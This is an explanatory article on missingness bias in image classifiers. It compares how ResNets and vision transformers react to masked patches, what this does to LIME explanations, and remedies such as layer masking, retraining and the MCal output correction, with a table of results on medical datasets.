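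With only ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, the result complicates the idea that frozen layers preserve a bias. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the connecting networks all learned to produce outputs suited to the same language model, which made the ten systems more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994 on their measure. The shared language model and training data could also have given all ten the same new biases.

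Their results also show that measured bias can depend heavily on the test pictures. The CLIP version with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole dataset had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. A user who checks an adapted model on one collection could miss a bias that is strong on another.

Position bias, by contrast, has no social content. The experiments in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* include house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit, and satellite images, where position is arbitrary. A larger source dataset did not reduce the bias. Models pretrained on ImageNet relied on position about as much as models trained from scratch on a ten-class subset of it. But models trained from scratch relied less on position when the researchers randomly rotated, stretched or shifted the training images. These changes tended to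 improve accuracy on datasets where position matters little, such as the satellite images, and to reduce it where position matters more, as with the house numbers.

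## How hiding part of an image misleads a model, and what vision transformers change

Jain and colleagues illustrate missingness bias with a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 classified the whole picture correctly, but when they blacked out three different random selections of patches, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Scattered black squares look a little like a crossword grid, so the ResNet seems to have classified the mask instead of the animal. When they removed the same patches from the input of ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, it predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug".

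This reveals little about which patches the ResNet needs to recognize a flatworm. The model's prediction changed with every selection of hidden patches, so every selection would seem essential.

### Deleting patches instead of painting them

Anyone who removes a region from a CNN's input has to fill the gap with something. Black is popular because inputs near zero are supposed to be neutral. Jain and colleagues consider black an arbitrary choice, since networks often add constants to their signals and the rest of the picture isn't black.

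A ViT doesn't need a filler. In *token dropping*, the researchers convert the whole image into tokens, delete the tokens for the patches they want to hide, and pass the rest through the attention layers with their original position codes.

Let $S$ be the set of remaining tokens. For token $i$, an attention layer computes

$$\sum_{j\in S} a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\in S}e^{s_{il}}}$$

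Here $v_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for its relevance to token $i$. Deleting a token removes its term from both sums, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If four tokens are equally relevant, each has a weight of 1/4, and after one deletion the other three have 1/3 each. A blacked-out patch stays in $S$ and contributes information about a black square.

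Dropping tokens might also bias a model's predictions, though. Jain and colleagues trained their standard ViTs on complete sets of tokens, so a set of 98 also differs from the training inputs. Only an experiment can show how much this difference affects the predictions.

### Ten thousand pictures with missing patches

For their main experiment, the team took every fifth image in ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in all, and removed increasing numbers of 16×16-pixel patches. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S. They had trained both models with only random crops and flips as augmentation, so the training images had no missing patches.

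They removed patches in random order, most relevant first, or least relevant first. They estimated relevance roughly, using a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50, and kept the order the same for both models. If anything, using a ResNet's map favours the ResNet when the least relevant patches are removed first.

To find out whether masking skewed the answers overall, they calculated the entropy of the predicted classes:

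$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of pictures the model assigns to class $c$. An even spread over 1,000 classes gives an entropy of 6.91. If half of all answers became "crossword puzzle" and the rest stayed evenly spread, the entropy would fall to 4.15. The ResNet's entropy dropped sharply as patches were removed, and its answers were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The ViT's answers stayed spread roughly evenly across classes.

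The team also counted how many individual predictions stayed the same as they removed patches. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, whereas most of the ViT's stayed the same after large parts of the image were gone. A model that still predicts "dog" after the dog is removed may be relying on the background, so an unchanged prediction isn't always a good sign. But removing a few background patches should rarely change a prediction, so the ResNet's quick changes still look like a flaw.

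When a prediction changed, the team measured how closely the new answer was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. "Sea slug" is a reasonable second guess for a flatworm, while "jigsaw puzzle" is not. By the time a quarter of the picture was missing, the ResNet's new answers were largely irrelevant to the picture, while the ViT's were still related to its original answers.

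The 2022 paper plots these results without tabulating them, but Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, give numbers for a similar test. They averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy as the share of blacked-out patches rose from none to all. The average was 34% when the most relevant patches were blacked out first and 18% when the order was random. If lost information were the main cause of the errors, removing the most relevant patches first should have lowered accuracy more. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the difference to the pattern of the black patches, because scattered squares look more like a maze than one connected black area does.

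### Other fillers, shapes and models

Changing the colour of the filler did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and got results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. It also leaves information behind, since the team could still roughly recognize what was in a picture after blurring all of it. More realistic fillers can have the same fault. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a generative model that fills the hole where a dog's snout was may draw another snout.

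The ResNet also showed the bias when the hidden regions were irregular superpixels or patches 14, 28, 32 or 56 pixels across, though the bias was weaker with very large patches. When the edge of a hidden region cut through a token's patch, the team dropped the whole token, so the ViT lost slightly more of the image than the ResNet in those tests. Other CNNs, including Inception-v3 and VGG-16, gave similar results.

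In one test, the team removed the people from 21,634 MS-COCO pictures and checked whether the models' lists of other objects stayed the same. The ViT's list changed less than the ResNet's.

In a control experiment, a ViT with blacked-out pixels instead of dropped tokens did much better than the ResNet on all three measures, and dropping tokens improved the results further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from using a ViT rather than from dropping tokens. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training, because the team used a different training recipe for each type of model, although the image augmentations were the same.

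### What the bias does to explanations

LIME fits its explanations to images with regions removed, so missingness bias can distort those explanations. Jain and colleagues first tested whether the explanations depended on the colour used to fill the removed regions. They ran LIME with eight filler colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

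Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. The ResNet's explanations agreed little more than random ones. A user who switched from black to white to hide patches could therefore get a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

The ViT's explanations agreed perfectly across colours, but token dropping guarantees this because it never uses a colour. Such agreement rules out one source of error but doesn't show that an explanation is right, since a method that always named the same 20 patches in the top left corner would also get a perfect score.

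The top-k ablation test comes closer to that question. It removes the *k* patches that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. A good explanation should change more predictions than a bad one. For each model, the team compared four explanations:

- LIME's explanation of the model itself
- LIME's explanation of a model with the same architecture but a different random seed
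- LIME's explanation of the other architecture
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish LIME from a random ranking. On the ViT, its own explanation changed predictions most often, followed by its twin's, while the ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

This is stronger evidence than the agreement across colours, because a poor explanation could have failed the test. Both LIME and the test removed patches by dropping tokens, so the result shows that LIME can predict the effects of doing this, but it doesn't prove that token dropping reveals what the model relies on in complete pictures.

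A ViT doesn't prevent bias in the test if the user goes back to filler pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) used nine fillers and 6,000 explanations to rank attribution methods by deletion, a similar test that removes the most important pixels first. For both a ViT and a ResNet-50, the ranking depended too much on the filler to be reliable. This doesn't contradict Jain and colleagues, who got better predictions from a ViT with blacked-out patches, because even a modest bias can change the order of methods with similar scores.

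Token dropping also cannot hide a patch partially, because a token is either present or absent. Jain and colleagues tried another explanation method, which learns a mask by gradually adjusting weights between 0 and 1 and can fade a patch partly to black. On the ResNet, its explanations were no better than random in the ablation test. They could not run it on the ViT with token dropping, which does not allow gradual adjustment.

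### Repairing a CNN

A CNN can learn to ignore black patches if it sees enough of them in training. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018 as RemOve And Retrain. Jain and colleagues adapted it by training new models with a random half of the patches removed. The new ResNet kept far more of its predictions when patches were removed, and its own LIME explanation ranked above the other three in the ablation test. The new ViT behaved much like the original.

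Hooker and colleagues themselves raised the objection that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a ResNet recognizes dogs by their ears. If it is retrained on images that often hide the ears, it may learn to use paws and fur as well. An accurate explanation of the retrained network could then mislead the user about the original. Replacing a CNN with a ViT has the same drawback, so token dropping mainly helps people who already use a ViT or are free to choose one.

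Balasubramanian and Feizi developed *layer masking* for people who need to examine an existing CNN. The method tracks the hidden area as the image passes through the network. Before each convolution, it sets the hidden values to zero, then fills a narrow strip along the edge with averages of neighboring visible values, so the filters process a smooth transition instead of a sharp black edge. Near the end, where the network would normally average its features over the whole image, the method averages only over the visible part.

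A ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly when half of each picture was missing in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its accuracy averaged 56% across several ways of dividing and removing regions, compared with 44% when grey filled the missing regions. Without the smooth strip, layer masking averaged 45%, so almost all of the improvement depended on avoiding sharp edges.

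Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. The researchers greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest in each of 512 pictures. Accuracy stayed at 70% when LIME had chosen the patches using black filler, but fell to 33% when it had used layer masking. Transformers were still more robust to missing patches than a ResNet with layer masking.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that a model can identify a hidden object from the outline of the hole, such as a black area in the shape of sunglasses. To measure this, they compared accuracy when the mask matched the object's exact outline with accuracy when the same mask was cut into quarters and rearranged. Layer masking reduced the model's use of the outline. Training with grey patches made a ResNet much more robust overall, but it still relied on the shape for some classes, including sunglasses. A ViT could in principle use the outline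 too, because the position codes of the remaining tokens show where the gap is.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Eric Wong, an author of both 2022 papers, later worked on a cheaper remedy. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and correct only its scores. Their method, MCal, turns the scores $z$ for a masked input into

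$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

The researchers fit $W$ and $b$ so that the model's corrected answer for the masked input matches its original answer for the complete input. For example, if black patches tend to add 2 points to the score for "healthy", $b$ can subtract those 2 points. With four classes, the correction has only 20 adjustable numbers. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of missing features.

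They measure missingness bias by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class frequencies:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

$p_c$ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs that it assigns to that class. If masking shifts the answers from 50% "tumour" and 50% "healthy" to 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 0.37. But if masking flipped every answer, the shares would stay at 50% and the divergence would be zero. Jain and colleagues' count of changed predictions would detect these changes.

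Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images with a ViT, two of exam questions with the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and three of tabular data with XGBoost, which combines decision trees. They compared it with retraining and with each model's own way of handling missing features. For the ViT, this was a modification, based on the 2022 paper, that blocks attention to the removed patches. The table gives the reported divergences, averaged over different fractions of missing features, where lower is better.

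| Dataset | Unmodified model | Model's own handling of missing features | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (images) | 0.1180 | 0.1400 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (images) | 0.1700 | 0.1500 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (images) | 0.1870 | 0.1540 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (text) | 0.1610 | 0.0268 | 0.1700 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (text) | 0.1890 | 0.1400 | 0.1520 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (tabular) | 0.1170 | 0.0814 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
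| Breast Cancer (tabular) | 0.1020 | 0.2130 | 0.0057 | under 0.0001 |
| Cardiotocography (tabular) | 0.1060 | 0.2850 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal had the lowest divergence on every dataset except brain MRI, where retraining did better. The ViT modification did surprisingly badly, given that dropping tokens had almost completely removed the skew in the 2022 ImageNet experiments. The modification reduced the divergence by 12% on chest X-rays and 18% on breast tissue, but increased it by 19% on brain MRI.

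Part of the explanation may be that the measure also counts reasonable changes as bias. If someone removes the patches that contain a tumour, "healthy" is the right answer for what remains, so even a perfect model would shift towards it. ImageNet has no class for pictures without an object, so there is no equally obvious answer when the object is removed. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this concern by noting that the skew persisted when they kept the central patches, where tumours are most likely. Brain scans also already contain a lot of black, so black filler may be less disruptive.

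MCal's scores also need some caution, because its training comes close to optimizing the KL measure used to score it. When the fit is optimal, the derivative of the loss with respect to each constant in $b$ is zero, so the average corrected probability of each class on the masked training inputs equals that class's share of answers on the complete ones. The KL measure counts top answers instead of averaging probabilities, so a score of zero isn't guaranteed, but a low score is expected. Fitting a separate correction for each fraction of missing features enforces this match at every fraction. With a single correction for all fractions, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

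Other results show that MCal does more than balance the totals. On the three datasets for which the researchers plotted accuracy, correction maintained or improved it, which would be unlikely if MCal only reshuffled answers. The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On brain scans, when the model was given only the features that LIME ranked highest, the score for the predicted class fell less with correction than without it. But the drops are plotted in raw scores, and a correction that halved every score would halve the drop without improving the ranking.

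Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact" of a model's outputs. That is plausible when masking just adds a few points to the "healthy" score. It would also hold for the flatworm if "flatworm" were still the ResNet's second choice after "crossword puzzle". But if the filler had disrupted the features so badly that the scores contained no sign of a flatworm, no correction of the scores could recover it. The team didn't test on ImageNet, where $W$ and $b$ would have about a million entries and could easily overfit. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) addresses the related problem that a model's confidence scores become unreliable on the altered inputs that explanation methods use.

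### Finding shortcuts by deleting tokens

Researchers have also used token dropping to look for the kind of bias that Salman's other paper is about. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, cite the 2022 result as the basis for their method. They delete one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. If the largest drop is 6 percentage points outside the box and 3 inside it, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the model relies on something other than the object.

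The method picked out watermarks in ImageNet pictures. In mammograms, it found cases where a fine-tuned ViT relied on chest fat outside the breast. The average ratio also depended on how the model was trained. On ImageNet pictures that all three tested ViTs classified correctly, it was 0.64 for a model trained with labels and 0.35 for DINO, a model of the same architecture trained without them.

A high ratio doesn't always indicate a fault. "Space bar" was among the classes with the highest ratios, but the rest of the keyboard, which lies outside the box, is a sensible clue to a space bar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their scores against known spurious correlations. Deleting one token at a time can also miss a shortcut that covers several patches, since a watermark may remain legible after losing one of them.
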